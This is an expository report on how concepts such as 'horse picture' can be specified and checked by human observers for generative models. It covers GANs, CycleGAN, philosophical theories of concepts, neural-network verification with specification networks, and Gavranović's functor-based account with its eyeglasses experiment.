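# Human-Checkable Concept Specifications for Generative Models

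## Generative models and the concepts they are meant to learn

A generative model is a computer program that produces new items, such as pictures of horses, after training on examples of the same kind. Its designers supply photographs rather than a written definition of a horse, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs statistically resemble the photographs. For example, in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) trained a system called CycleGAN on 939 photographs of wild horses and 1,177 of zebras to turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras and vice versa.

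Copying the 939 photographs would be easy but pointless, because the model has to handle horses outside the collection, including horses that nobody ever photographed. Success is hard to certify because there is no complete list of horse pictures to compare the outputs with, and nobody has a formula that separates horse pictures from all others. But people can judge the outputs by looking at them, and *Learning Functors using Gradient Descent* (Gavranović, 2020) bases a mathematical account of such systems on that ability. Nobody can write out the function that turns a horse into a zebra, but a person can try a candidate function on several inputs and tell whether it did a good job.

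In this report, the *concept* is the full set of horse pictures, whether or not anyone has taken them. The *dataset* is the finite part of that set that the designers have for training. The *observer* is the person who judges whether a picture belongs to the concept. How much the observer can decide by looking depends on what these models compute, which is explained below, starting with how a computer stores an image.

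### Images as points in a space

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. An image 64 pixels wide and 64 high therefore consists of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, these 12,288 numbers fix a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions, called the *embedding space*. Every possible image of this size is a point in that space. Gavranović uses the 64 by 64 case as an example, and treats the dataset as a subset of the concept and the concept as a subset of the embedding space.

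If an image consists of 12,288 numbers, each stored at one of 256 levels, as is common in image files, there are 256^12,288 possible images, or about 10^29,592. Estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at about 10^80. Nearly all of these images look like television static, and picking them at random would almost certainly never produce a picture of a horse.

The concept occupies a tiny fraction of this space but still contains far too many images to list. If each of the 12,288 numbers in a single horse photograph can either stay the same or move by one level out of 256, there are 2^12,288 possible images, or about 10^3,699, and almost anyone would say they all show the same horse. A thousand photographs are a minute fraction of that number. CycleGAN worked with images of 256 by 256 pixels, which take 196,608 numbers each, so its embedding space was vastly larger still.

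### The generator and the discriminator

CycleGAN builds on the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN consists of two neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The *generator*, G, takes a list z of, say, a hundred random numbers and returns an image G(z). The *discriminator*, D, takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the dataset rather than the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

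One formula covers the training of both, with 𝔼 standing for an average over real images x or over random inputs z:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \Big( \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big] \Big)$$

The objective is the sum of two averages. The first is the average, over real images x, of the logarithm of the probability that D gives to x being real. The second is the average, over random inputs z, of the logarithm of the probability that D gives to G(z) being generated. Training changes D to maximize the sum and G to minimize it.

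If D returns 0.9 on real images and 0.2 on generated ones, the sum is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33 in natural logarithms, which is close to its upper limit of zero. If the generator improves until D can do no better than return 0.5 for every image, the sum falls to log 0.5 + log 0.5, or about −1.39.

In practice, training alternates between the two networks. The algorithm draws a batch of real images and a batch of random inputs and adjusts D's parameters slightly to raise the sum. It then draws new random inputs and adjusts G's parameters slightly to lower it. Early in training, D rejects G's crude images with near certainty, so the second term is nearly flat and gives G little slope to follow. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same fixed point but a much steeper slope early on.

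They also proved where the game ends under ideal conditions. Write p_data for the distribution that the real images come from and p_g for the distribution of the generator's outputs. For a fixed generator the best possible discriminator returns

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Substituting the optimal discriminator D into the objective gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p_data and p_g. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are equal. The generator therefore does best exactly when p_g equals p_data, and D then returns ½ everywhere.

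This is a strong result about an idealised game. The proof assumes that the networks can represent any function and that p_data is fully known, while actual training uses networks of limited size and a finite set of photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that fully optimising D on a finite dataset would make it overfit to peculiarities of those particular images. They also described a failure in which G maps too many different random inputs to the same image, which they called "the Helvetica scenario" and later authors call mode collapse.

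Even in the ideal case, the objective does not refer to horses. The concept enters only through someone's choice of photographs. Training also does not turn the discriminator D into a *membership test*, a procedure that takes one item and determines whether it belongs to the concept. D separates dataset images from generated ones, and if the generator G were perfect, D would return ½ for every horse. D's output is useful for training G but gives an observer no information about what a horse looks like.

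### Push-forward

When a function is applied to inputs drawn from some distribution, the distribution of its outputs is called the *push-forward* of the input distribution through the function. Thus p_g is the push-forward of the distribution of z through the generator. The term becomes important when the input is itself a picture.

Two functions can disagree on most inputs and still have the same push-forward. For example, one rule might map a fair die's rolls of 1 and 2 to "bay" and the rest to "grey", while another maps 5 and 6 to "bay" and the rest to "grey". The rules disagree on four of the six rolls, but both have a push-forward of one third bay and two thirds grey.

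Goodfellow and colleagues defined p_g this way, as the distribution of G(z) when z is random, so a GAN's adversarial training is an attempt to make a push-forward equal to p_data. The ambiguity in the die example is harmless for an ordinary GAN, because it doesn't matter which random numbers produce which horse, but it is most of the problem for a system that has to turn a particular horse image into a particular zebra image.

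### CycleGAN

A network can learn to turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras from two unpaired datasets, one of horses and one of zebras. Training on pairs would require the correct zebra for each horse, but no one can photograph the same animal as both, and Zhu and colleagues, who built the unpaired system, remark that for such tasks "the desired output is not even well-defined".

CycleGAN has four networks. One generator, G, maps horse pictures to zebra pictures, and the other, F, maps zebra pictures to horse pictures. One discriminator receives zebra photographs and G's outputs and learns to separate them. The other does the same for horse photographs and F's outputs. With X for the horses and Y for the zebras, the full loss is

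$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_Y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F, D_X) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G, F)$$

The first two terms are GAN objectives like those above, except that the generator's input is a picture instead of random numbers. On their own, they require only that G's outputs on horse pictures follow the distribution of zebra pictures, and that F's outputs on zebra pictures follow the distribution of horse pictures. Zhu and colleagues point out that infinitely many functions satisfy this condition. A network could match horse pictures to zebra pictures in any shuffled order and score just as well.

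The third term is there to narrow the choice. It expresses *cycle consistency*, the requirement that mapping an item to the other concept and back returns the same item:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1\big]$$

The cycle-consistency loss uses G to turn a horse picture into a zebra and F to turn the result back into a horse, then sums the absolute differences between the pixel values of the returned picture and the original. It does the same starting from zebras. Zhu and colleagues gave this loss a weight λ of 10 in all their experiments. They took the idea from translators, who check a French version of an English sentence by having it translated back into English. G can pass this check even if it pairs horses with arbitrary zebras, as long as F reverses the pairing.

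Some engineering choices affect what the system can learn. To steady the training, Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors. Training adjusts G to bring the discriminator's score for a generated image close to 1, and adjusts the discriminator to give 1 to photographs and 0 to generated images. They also updated the discriminators on a store of 50 earlier outputs as well as the latest ones. Each discriminator classifies overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels as real or generated, rather than scoring the whole picture. A patch covers about 7 per cent of a 256 by 256 image, so this presumably rewards convincing stripes and grass more directly than it rewards an animal with the right number of legs.

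### What has replaced GANs

GANs no longer lead image generation. Tselepi, Sestito and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-centric generative AI models*, trace the change to diffusion models, which from 2020 on trained more stably than GANs and soon passed them in quality and diversity. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually over many steps, using a network that has learned to predict the noise added to dataset images. In flow matching, the network learns the direction of travel along a path, often a straight line, from a noise image to a dataset image. An autoregressive model cuts an image into pieces called tokens and predicts each from the ones before it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, count hybrids of these methods among the main frontier directions and limit GANs to jobs where one-step speed and fine control matter most. Developers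 do not always say which method they use. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, but declined to specify the method behind its later Images 2.0, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). The original question remains, because all these models still learn a concept from a finite set of examples. Captions now attach the word "horse" to some of the pictures, which helps, but the set is still finite. The developers of one large model, HunyuanImage 3.0, started from more than 10 billion images and kept fewer than half, as Wu and colleagues report. That is far more than 939 but negligible compared with 10^29,592. Outputs have grown as well. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its products, far more than any observer will inspect.

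### Four claims about a trained model

"The model has learned horses" can mean four different things, and evidence for one may be poor evidence for the others. A generator has *validity* if all its outputs belong to the concept, which here means they are all horses. It has *coverage* if it can produce every kind of instance, including foals and carthorses. It has learned the *intended concept* if it has generalised from the dataset to the set its designers had in mind, rather than to a similar set that contains the same photographs. A transformation is *faithful* if its output belongs to the target concept and preserves what it should of the input.

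One of these claims can easily hold while another fails. A generator that produces only one realistic horse image gives valid outputs but covers almost none of the concept. The CycleGAN horse photographs came from the "wild horse" class of ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, so a model that produced every sort of wild horse but never a saddled one might have learned its dataset's label perfectly and still have missed the concept "horse". Gavranović raises the same doubt about a dataset of male faces. A generator that turns each horse picture into a flawless zebra facing the other way on a different hillside always gives valid outputs, but it does not transform the original picture faithfully.

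## Ways to specify a concept without listing its instances

To judge whether a generator has learned what a horse is, we have to decide what counts as a picture of a horse, and we can't list every such picture. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several alternatives to a complete list. Most work well for typical horses but have problems with other cases.

### Definitions, prototypes and examples

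The oldest way to specify a concept without listing its instances is to define it by conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. Zoologists define the domestic horse by descent. This determines which animals are horses, including those nobody will ever see, but not which pictures count as pictures of horses. Most people would call a photograph of a bronze horse statue a picture of a horse, even though the statue has no ancestors. A definition by visible features, such as four legs, hooves and a mane, applies to pictures more directly, but it includes donkeys and excludes a horse that has lost a leg.

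The lack of a formula that defines a concept in terms of pixel values is a constant obstacle to proving facts about neural networks. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that if people could formalise correctness for such image tasks, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, observe that the field has mostly settled for local robustness, the requirement that tiny changes to an input leave the output the same. This requirement does not test correctness, since a network that gives every picture the same label would meet it.

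Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that everyday words have definitions of this kind. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he looked for something common to all games, found only overlapping similarities, and compared them to the resemblances within a family. Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis tested the idea in 1975 by having people list the attributes of 20 items in each of six categories, such as furniture and fruit. Almost no attribute belonged to all 20 items in a category, and the items people rated as most typical were those that shared the most attributes with the rest.

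In the theory that grew out of this work, a concept has a prototype, which is either its most typical case or a summary of typical features, and items belong to the concept to the extent that they resemble the prototype. This describes typical cases well but leaves the concept's boundary unclear. A zebra seen from the side looks far more like a typical picture of a horse than a close-up of a horse's nostril does, but only the close-up shows a horse. The boundary also depends on context. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) describes William Labov's finding that people may call a cup a bowl or a vase if they have soup or flowers in mind.

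A designer can also provide examples, as Zhu and colleagues did with their 939 horse photographs. The examples establish only that they themselves belong to the concept. To classify anything else, a program needs a measure of similarity, which the examples do not supply. By pixel values, a brown cow on a meadow may well be closer to the stored photographs than a white horse in snow. Achille and Soatto (2022) point out in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* that a collection of photographs labelled "kitchen" could equally represent "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff". Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke developed this kind of gap into a general problem about finite evidence.

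### Extension and intension

Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, asked how an investigator could close such a gap for one living speaker. A word's *extension* is the class of things it applies to, and its *intension* is the general condition a thing must meet for the word to apply. Carnap imagined a linguist who knows no German and studies how a man named Karl uses it. The linguist points at animals, notes Karl's replies, and sorts the animals into those Karl calls "Hund", those he refuses to call "Hund", and those on which he will not commit himself. The size of the last group shows how vague the word is for Karl.

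Two linguists studying Karl, a German speaker, could agree on which of the animals on Earth he would call a "Pferd" and still write different dictionary entries, one "Pferd: horse" and the other "Pferd: horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, no actual animal favours either entry. W. V. Quine held that no fact makes one entry right and the other wrong. Carnap disagreed, because the linguists can also ask Karl about merely possible cases. They might point at a horse and tell him to imagine it with one horn in the middle of its forehead, or show him a picture of a unicorn, and ask whether that would be a Pferd. A yes would support "horse or unicorn", and a no would support "horse".

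This procedure also reveals vagueness that rarely shows in everyday life. People almost never hesitate over whether an animal they meet is human, so "Mensch" has a fairly sharp extension. But if the linguist describes creatures halfway between man and lion, or man and hawk, Karl has no ready answer, because he has never needed one. Half-trained image generators produce many in-between cases, such as a horse with five legs or one whose hindquarters dissolve into grass, and an observer may not have a settled view on whether those are horses either.

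Carnap's method suits pictures better than animals, because a screen can display any point in the embedding space, whereas nobody can bring Karl a unicorn. The set of all possible horse pictures, including those nobody has taken, is therefore closer to an intension than to an extension. Carnap suggested defining a word's intension as its range, or all the possible kinds of object it applies to. Later logicians treated intensions as functions that return an extension for each possible situation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* quotes David Lewis tracing that plan back to Carnap.

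On Carnap's account, an intension is a disposition. Karl means horse by "Pferd" if he is disposed to apply the word to horses and to nothing else. Carnap described two ways of investigating a disposition. To learn how well a car accelerates at 10 miles an hour, someone can drive it, or can study the engine and calculate. With people, only observing what they say is practical, since nobody understands the nervous system well enough to calculate what Karl would say. Carnap added that an investigator with the blueprint of a talking robot could in principle calculate its response to every possible case.

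### Response-dependence

For Carnap's linguist, Karl's answers are evidence of what Karl means. A bolder view holds that for some concepts, the answers of the right people settle what falls under the concept. Mark Johnston introduced the term *response-dependent* for such concepts in 1989, and Philip Pettit and Crispin Wright developed versions of their own. The common form is:

> x is C if and only if suitable observers in suitable conditions would judge x to be C.

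"Red" is the standard example. Whether "picture of a horse" is another depends on how one fills in the formula.

If "suitable observers" just means people who are good at recognising C, the formula is true of every concept and so doesn't explain any of them. Wright therefore required a substantive description of the observers and conditions that does not rely on facts about which things are C. For red, "people with statistically normal colour vision" comes close to meeting this requirement. For horse pictures, one could try "adults with ordinary eyesight who have seen many horses", but these people will mistake some mules for horses. Vets would make fewer mistakes, but the reason for preferring them is that they know which animals are horses, and the description cannot rely on that fact. Ordinary observers also disagree with one another, and psychologists can measure how much.

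Choosing the conditions is just as awkward. A picture that looks like a horse for a tenth of a second at thumbnail size may look like a heap of blankets at full size, and a caption can change the judgement. Pettit's proposal relies on what people already do when they disagree. They look for something that interfered with one of the judgements, such as bad light, and discount that judgement. Suitable conditions are those in which people find no such interference. This seems right as a description of ordinary practice, but it leaves the list of conditions open-ended, so a designer who wants to run a test has to stipulate a viewing time and a screen size. Pictures do avoid one classic difficulty, because an image file stays the same whether or not anyone looks at it. Johnston illustrated the difficulty with a chameleon that is green in the dark but turns red whenever someone is about to switch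 on the light, so that nobody ever judges it to be green.

Even if someone fills in both blanks, the formula could hold just because observers detect C reliably. A good thermometer reads 20 degrees when and only when the room is at 20 degrees, but the reading does not make the room warm. For a concept to be response-dependent, x must be C because observers would judge it to be C. Being funny plausibly meets this condition, since a joke that no suitable audience would ever find funny is not funny. Being a horse does not meet it. Johnston observed that "she judged it a horse because it was a horse" is an ordinary, informative explanation, which would be nearly empty if being a horse consisted in prompting that judgement.

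Hilary Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) gives the best-known case of something that people would judge to be an instance of a concept when it is not. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth would have made the same judgements about any glass of either liquid. Putnam argued that "water" on Earth nevertheless meant only H₂O, because speakers used the word for whatever was the same stuff as the samples around them. The same argument applies to an animal that looks and behaves exactly like a horse but shares no ancestor with the horses on Earth. Every observer would wrongly judge it to be a horse. Adding a DNA test to the "suitable conditions" would correct the judgement, but the observer would no longer be judging by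 looking.

A good reply for pictures is that "looks like a horse in this image" can be response-dependent even though "is a horse" is not. A photograph of the twin animal and a photograph of a horse could be identical in every pixel, and a generator outputs only images, so nothing in its output could separate the two animals. Nor can "horse picture" mean a photograph of an actual horse, because a GAN doesn't photograph anything. That leaves "looks like a horse in this image", and it is hard to see what could make every suitable observer wrong about that.

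The reply is limited because an observer who approves a picture certifies only its appearance. For pictures of horses, that is usually what people want. It would not be enough for a generator of X-rays that show malignant tumours, because whether a shadow is malignant depends on the tissue, and a radiologist can only estimate that from the image.

### Deciding and listing

One way to specify a concept is with a membership test, such as an observer who can sort any picture into "horse" or "not a horse". The test defines the whole concept, but it must give a verdict even on hard cases, such as a single ear behind a hedge, and it does not directly produce new horse pictures. A program that generates instances does, but it may be of little help in classifying a picture from another source. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026) surveys theories of the mind that use both programs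 that test membership and programs that generate instances. One system, by Brenden Lake and colleagues, represents a handwritten character as a small program made of parts and pen strokes, which can produce a new example of the character each time it runs. They worked with 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems.

Achille and Soatto set out the exact relation between the two kinds of program. A *decider* stops on every input and returns 1 for members and 0 for everything else. An *enumerator* eventually lists every member and never lists anything else. (Achille and Soatto call them "discriminator" and "generator", but they are not the GAN networks of those names, which come with no such guarantees.)

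Anyone who has a decider can build an enumerator. Suppose the items are strips of three pixels, each black (1) or white (0), and the concept is "exactly one black pixel". The decider counts the 1s. The enumerator goes through the eight strips from 000 to 111, runs the decider on each, and prints those that pass: 001, 010 and 100. This method also works for infinite spaces, as long as a program can go through the items one by one.

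An enumerator cannot always be turned into a decider. Any item on an enumerator's list belongs to the concept, but an item that has not appeared may be a non-member or may simply not have been reached yet. Achille and Soatto's example is the set of computer programs that eventually stop when started with no input. An enumerator for this set can number all the programs and, at stage t, run the first t programs for t steps each and print any that have stopped. Suppose program 1 stops after two steps, program 2 runs forever and program 3 stops after five steps. Program 1 appears on the list at stage 2 and program 3 at stage 5. Program 2 never appears, but someone watching the list at stage 1,000,000 cannot rule out that it will stop one step later. Every program that stops is eventually listed, so this procedure enumerates the set. A decider for the same set would solve the halting problem,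 which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do.

There are only finitely many images of a given size, so in theory a table with one entry per picture is a decider for any concept of 64 by 64 pictures. That table would need about 10^29,592 entries, so for images the difference between deciding and listing is a matter of computing resources. An observer who inspected a billion points of the embedding space per second could list all the horse pictures in about 10^29,583 seconds, compared with the roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds that have passed since the Big Bang.

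### Networks as specifications

Because human observers are slow, designers often use a trained classifier as the membership test. It gives an answer for any point in the embedding space within milliseconds, and its parameters are a complete blueprint of the kind Carnap imagined for his robot. But its answers may be wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that changes too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier change its answer entirely, so a picture that any observer would call a horse may get a different label.

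Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, made networks of this kind part of formal specifications. Their main example is a self-driving car that has to slow down when a stop sign comes into view. No one can write down in pixels what all stop signs look like, so they propose training a separate *specification network*, g, to detect stop signs. If f is the network that controls the car and x is a camera image, the requirement becomes:

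$$\text{if } g(x) = \text{yes, then } f(x) = \text{decelerate}$$

Their software does Carnap's calculation from the blueprint by translating both networks into constraints, with a variable for each neuron. A solver then searches for an image that breaks the rule. If the solver proves none exists, the rule holds for every possible image, including untested ones.

Xie and colleagues tried the method on small classifiers of handwritten digits and of traffic signs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. One rule required the classifier, f, to output a class whenever a specification network, g, detected that class. The solver found violations for the digit networks in every run that finished, and it proved the rule for all the traffic-sign networks. But such a proof shows only that the two networks agree, so it could succeed even if g missed most signs, and the rule would be trivially true if g never returned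 "yes". Xie and colleagues report no accuracy figures for their specification networks, and those used for this traffic-sign rule had only three hidden layers of five neurons each. They advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two are less likely to share errors. This helps only if the two datasets have different gaps. If neither contains a sign half covered in snow, both networks may miss it.

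A model trained on a vast number of captioned images should have fewer gaps. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, used CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space so that an image and its caption point in similar directions. To represent the concept "wheels", they averaged the vectors of several captions that mention wheels. The strength of the concept in an image is then the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. With v(x) for the image's vector, a typical specification is:

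$$\text{if the classifier outputs “truck”, then } \cos(v(x), \text{wheels}) > \cos(v(x), \text{ears})$$

Mangal and colleagues state that their proofs are sound only relative to the meaning that words have in CLIP, so they also had to check CLIP. They used 26,000 photographs in ten classes, which people had labelled with 18 attributes. They used these labels to derive 522 comparisons that should hold, such as ranking wheels above wings for trucks, and counted how often each held on test images. The rates for trucks were consistently high, except in comparisons involving the attribute "text". They also fitted a linear map from a separate classifier's internal vectors to CLIP's in order to examine that classifier, but this link was weaker. For example, CLIP recognised a plane in one photograph, but the classifier's vector for the same photograph was among those for ships.

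The specifying network therefore needs a specification of its own, and in this study the chain of specifications ended with people marking attributes on photographs. Such a chain is still useful if each link is easier to check than the one before. Xie and colleagues' car benefits because recognising a stop sign is much easier to test than driving. A horse generator gains speed but benefits less in ease of checking, because its specifying network has to do exactly what the observer does and can only be tested by comparing it with observers.

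Work since then has made specification networks more practical without removing this dependence. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, extended the standard language for verification queries so that one query can cover several networks instead of just one. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) keeps comparisons like those of Mangal and colleagues but replaces formal proof with statistics. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, still take their concepts from CLIP but add a sanity check on the map between the two sets of vectors. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) gives reason to question this reliance on CLIP. It sets out formally what an ideal CLIP would have to get right about objects, their attributes and their layout in a scene, and concludes that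 CLIP falls short.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin, Neider and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating large models as "constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles" and checking their outputs independently wherever correctness can be specified formally. Nobody can formally specify correctness for pictures of horses, so a person has to do the independent check.

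## The concept as a structure that an observer can check

A person can check a generative model only if the concept is something that a person can recognise. The master's thesis *Compositional Deep Learning* (Gavranović, 2019) includes this condition in its definition of a concept, and Gavranović's 2020 paper repeats the definition almost word for word. A concept includes maps as well as pictures, such as all horse pictures, all zebra pictures, and the intended ways of turning one into the other. The definition uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things combine, and is easiest to understand through databases.

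### Schemas and functors

A database designer starts with a schema, which specifies the tables and how they refer to one another, and fills in the entries later. Gavranović's toy schema has two dots, "Beatle" and "Rock-and-roll instrument", and one arrow between them, "Played". The filled-in database lists four Beatles and five instruments. It maps George to lead guitar, John to rhythm guitar, Paul to bass guitar and Ringo to drums, and leaves the keyboard unassigned.

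A schema can also contain equations between paths. In a staff database, the designer might require employees to be in the same department as their managers by equating the path from employee to manager to department with the path from employee to department.

CycleGAN's schema has two dots, Horse and Zebra, with an arrow G from Horse to Zebra and an arrow F back. A path is any run of arrows in which each starts where the previous one ended. Each dot also has an empty path, written id, which stands for doing nothing. Gavranović adds two equations, in which F ∘ G means "first G, then F":

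$$F \circ G = \text{id}_{\text{Horse}} \qquad\qquad G \circ F = \text{id}_{\text{Zebra}}$$

This is cycle consistency, stated without reference to any particular picture. The equations reduce the schema's infinitely many different paths, such as G, then F, then G again, to only four (G, F and the two empty paths), because they make every longer path equal to one of these.

A *functor* fills in a schema by assigning a set to each dot and a function to each arrow. A longer path gets the function that applies its arrows' functions in order, and an empty path gets the function that returns its input unchanged. If the schema equates two paths, their functions must be equal.

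For example, suppose the set for Horse is {h₁, h₂}, the set for Zebra is {z₁, z₂}, and G sends h₁ to z₁ and h₂ to z₂. If F sends z₁ to h₁ and z₂ to h₂, the assignment is a functor. If F sends both zebras to h₁, applying G and then F sends h₂ to h₁, which breaks the first equation. The assignment is still a functor on the bare graph but not on the schema with equations, and training depends on this difference.

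### What the observer has to be able to tell

The horse and zebra photographs are unpaired, so Gavranović defines a dataset as an assignment of sets only, with nothing for the arrows. The embedding space also assigns a set to each dot. For each dot A, the concept's set lies between the two:

$$\text{dataset}(A) \;\subseteq\; \text{concept}(A) \;\subseteq\; \text{embedding space}(A)$$

Unlike the dataset, the concept also assigns a function to each arrow. Gavranović's reason is that the concept's sets are complete by definition, so every horse picture has a counterpart in the set of zebra pictures. A concept is thus a functor on the schema with equations.

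Nobody can write such a functor down. Gavranović instead requires a human observer to be able to do two things:

- Given any dot A and any point in the embedding space, the observer can tell whether the point belongs to concept(A).
- Given a function from one of the concept's sets to another, the observer can tell whether it is a function that the concept assigns to the schema.

An observer can judge a picture by looking at it once, but a function that turns horse pictures into zebra pictures is much harder to judge because it has a separate output for every horse picture. Observers can try it on several inputs, as in Gavranović's horse-and-zebra example. One bad zebra is enough to reject the function, but good zebras for those inputs don't show that it works on the rest.

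The example also doesn't match the requirement, which concerns whether a function *is* the concept's only map from horses to zebras. The example concerns whether a function did a good job, and many functions could. If we slightly altered the flank stripes on every zebra produced by a function that passes every test, an observer would presumably approve both versions. At most one of them can be the concept's map, and even testing every input would not settle which. The requirement makes more sense if "the intended map" means a family of acceptable functions, but then the concept is no longer a single functor.

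For an ordinary GAN, the requirement about functions constrains almost nothing. The schema is a single arrow from "latent space", the space of random inputs, to "image". Gavranović describes the concept's set at "latent space" as just some kind of indexing set. Since it doesn't matter which random numbers produce which face, the observer has nothing to check the map against.

### Training without the observer

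The goal of training is to find networks whose functor matches the concept. Networks with random initial parameters almost certainly break the equations, so they do not form a functor on the full schema. They do form one on the bare graph, whatever their parameters are. Gavranović therefore starts there and penalises violations of the equations. For an equation between two paths p and q that start at A, the *path-equivalence loss* is

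$$\mathcal{L}_{p=q} = \mathbb{E}_{a \,\in\, \text{dataset}(A)}\big[\,\|p(a) - q(a)\|_1\,\big]$$

This extends the cycle-consistency loss to any pair of equated paths. The full loss adds an adversarial term for each arrow:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{arrows } f:\,A \to B} \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(f, D_B) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{\text{equations } p=q} \mathcal{L}_{p=q}$$

Gavranović uses a Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator D_B gives each picture a score that can be any number, not a probability. The adversarial term for an arrow from A to B is the average score of B's dataset items minus the average score of the arrow's outputs on A's dataset items. For the Horse and Zebra schema, the formula gives CycleGAN's loss, apart from the choice of adversarial term. The single-arrow schema has no equations, so only an ordinary GAN's loss remains.

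Gavranović then applies a standard theorem. Suppose the trained networks give a functor H on the bare graph, and H assigns the same function to any two paths that the schema equates. Then exactly one functor H′ on the schema with equations agrees with H. This is because H′ must assign one function to each bundle of equated paths. All paths in a bundle have the same function under H, so H′ can use that function, and any other choice would disagree with H.

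"Exactly one" means that H determines H′. The theorem doesn't establish that the data determine H, and a second training run could produce a different H with its own H′.

The theorem also needs the equations to hold for every item in the sets, but the loss measures them only on the dataset. Gavranović writes that the unique functor exists when the path-equivalence loss is zero, but zero loss establishes this only for much smaller sets. CycleGAN, for example, uses 939 horse photographs and 1,177 zebra photographs. If the loss is zero, applying G and then F returns every horse photograph unchanged, and applying F and then G returns every zebra photograph unchanged. The equations still hold if we add F's outputs on the zebra photographs to the horse set and G's outputs on the horse photographs to the zebra set, because for any zebra photograph y, G maps F(y) to y and F maps y back to F(y). Gavranović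 defines a restriction of this kind, to the smallest sets that contain the dataset and everything the networks make from it. In this example, each set has at most 2,116 pictures, while the concept contains more than 10^3,699 horse pictures. Whether the equations also hold for those depends on how well the networks generalise.

As with an ordinary GAN, the loss uses only the dataset, so the observer has no part in training. The 2020 paper lists the concept as one of five components of a training task. The thesis lists three components, leaving out the concept, and describes the same training procedure. A person's judgement affects the result before training, when someone chooses the photographs and equations, and afterwards, when someone looks at the outputs.

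### Adding and removing glasses

Gavranović tested the approach on what the thesis and the paper call the *product task*. Let A be the set of pictures of faces without glasses, B the set of pictures of glasses, and AB the set of pictures of people wearing glasses. The set A × B consists of all pairs of a face and a pair of glasses. One network, c, composes a pair into a single picture, and another, d, decomposes a picture into a pair:

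$$c: A \times B \to AB \qquad\qquad d: AB \to A \times B$$

The equations require c and d to be inverses. The schema is therefore the same as CycleGAN's except for the labels on its dots, and only the dataset connects it to glasses.

In a warm-up experiment, Gavranović trained networks on artificial pictures to separate a coloured circle from a background of coloured stripes and to recombine the two. The equations alone would have allowed a network to encode each colour as a different one, so Gavranović added a loss term to keep the colours the same. The networks learned the task quickly but made slight errors in colour.

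The main experiment used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels each. Gavranović put the photographs labeled "Eyeglasses" in one dataset and all the others in another. There were no pictures of glasses on their own, so Gavranović used lists of 100 random numbers instead. The network c turns a face and such a list into a picture of the person wearing glasses, and d turns a picture with glasses into a face without glasses and a list. Gavranović shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels to fit the available computing power, which left a pair of glasses only a few pixels high. The path-equivalence weight γ was 20. The discriminators were updated 50 times for each generator update during the first 50 steps, and 5 times after that.

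The experiments tested whether c could put glasses on a given person, whether a new list of numbers would change the glasses, and whether the same list would give different people the same glasses. Gavranović reports success on all three. The glasses fit faces seen at an angle, and their general style stayed the same from one person to the next. But training was unstable, the glasses showed little variety, the images lost some quality, and d sometimes left a faint outline where the glasses had been. Apart from the loss values, the only evaluation was visual inspection of the generated images.

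This is the observer's check from the definition, applied to a small sample. Anyone can see a leftover outline in an individual picture, but the check is much less informative about the map. A few rows of faces can show that a person stays recognisable in those rows, but they don't give a failure rate for the other faces in CelebA. The "Eyeglasses" label had also already sorted the photographs by exactly the property that the networks had to learn, although, as Gavranović stresses, the networks' inputs did not specify that the pictures contained people or glasses.

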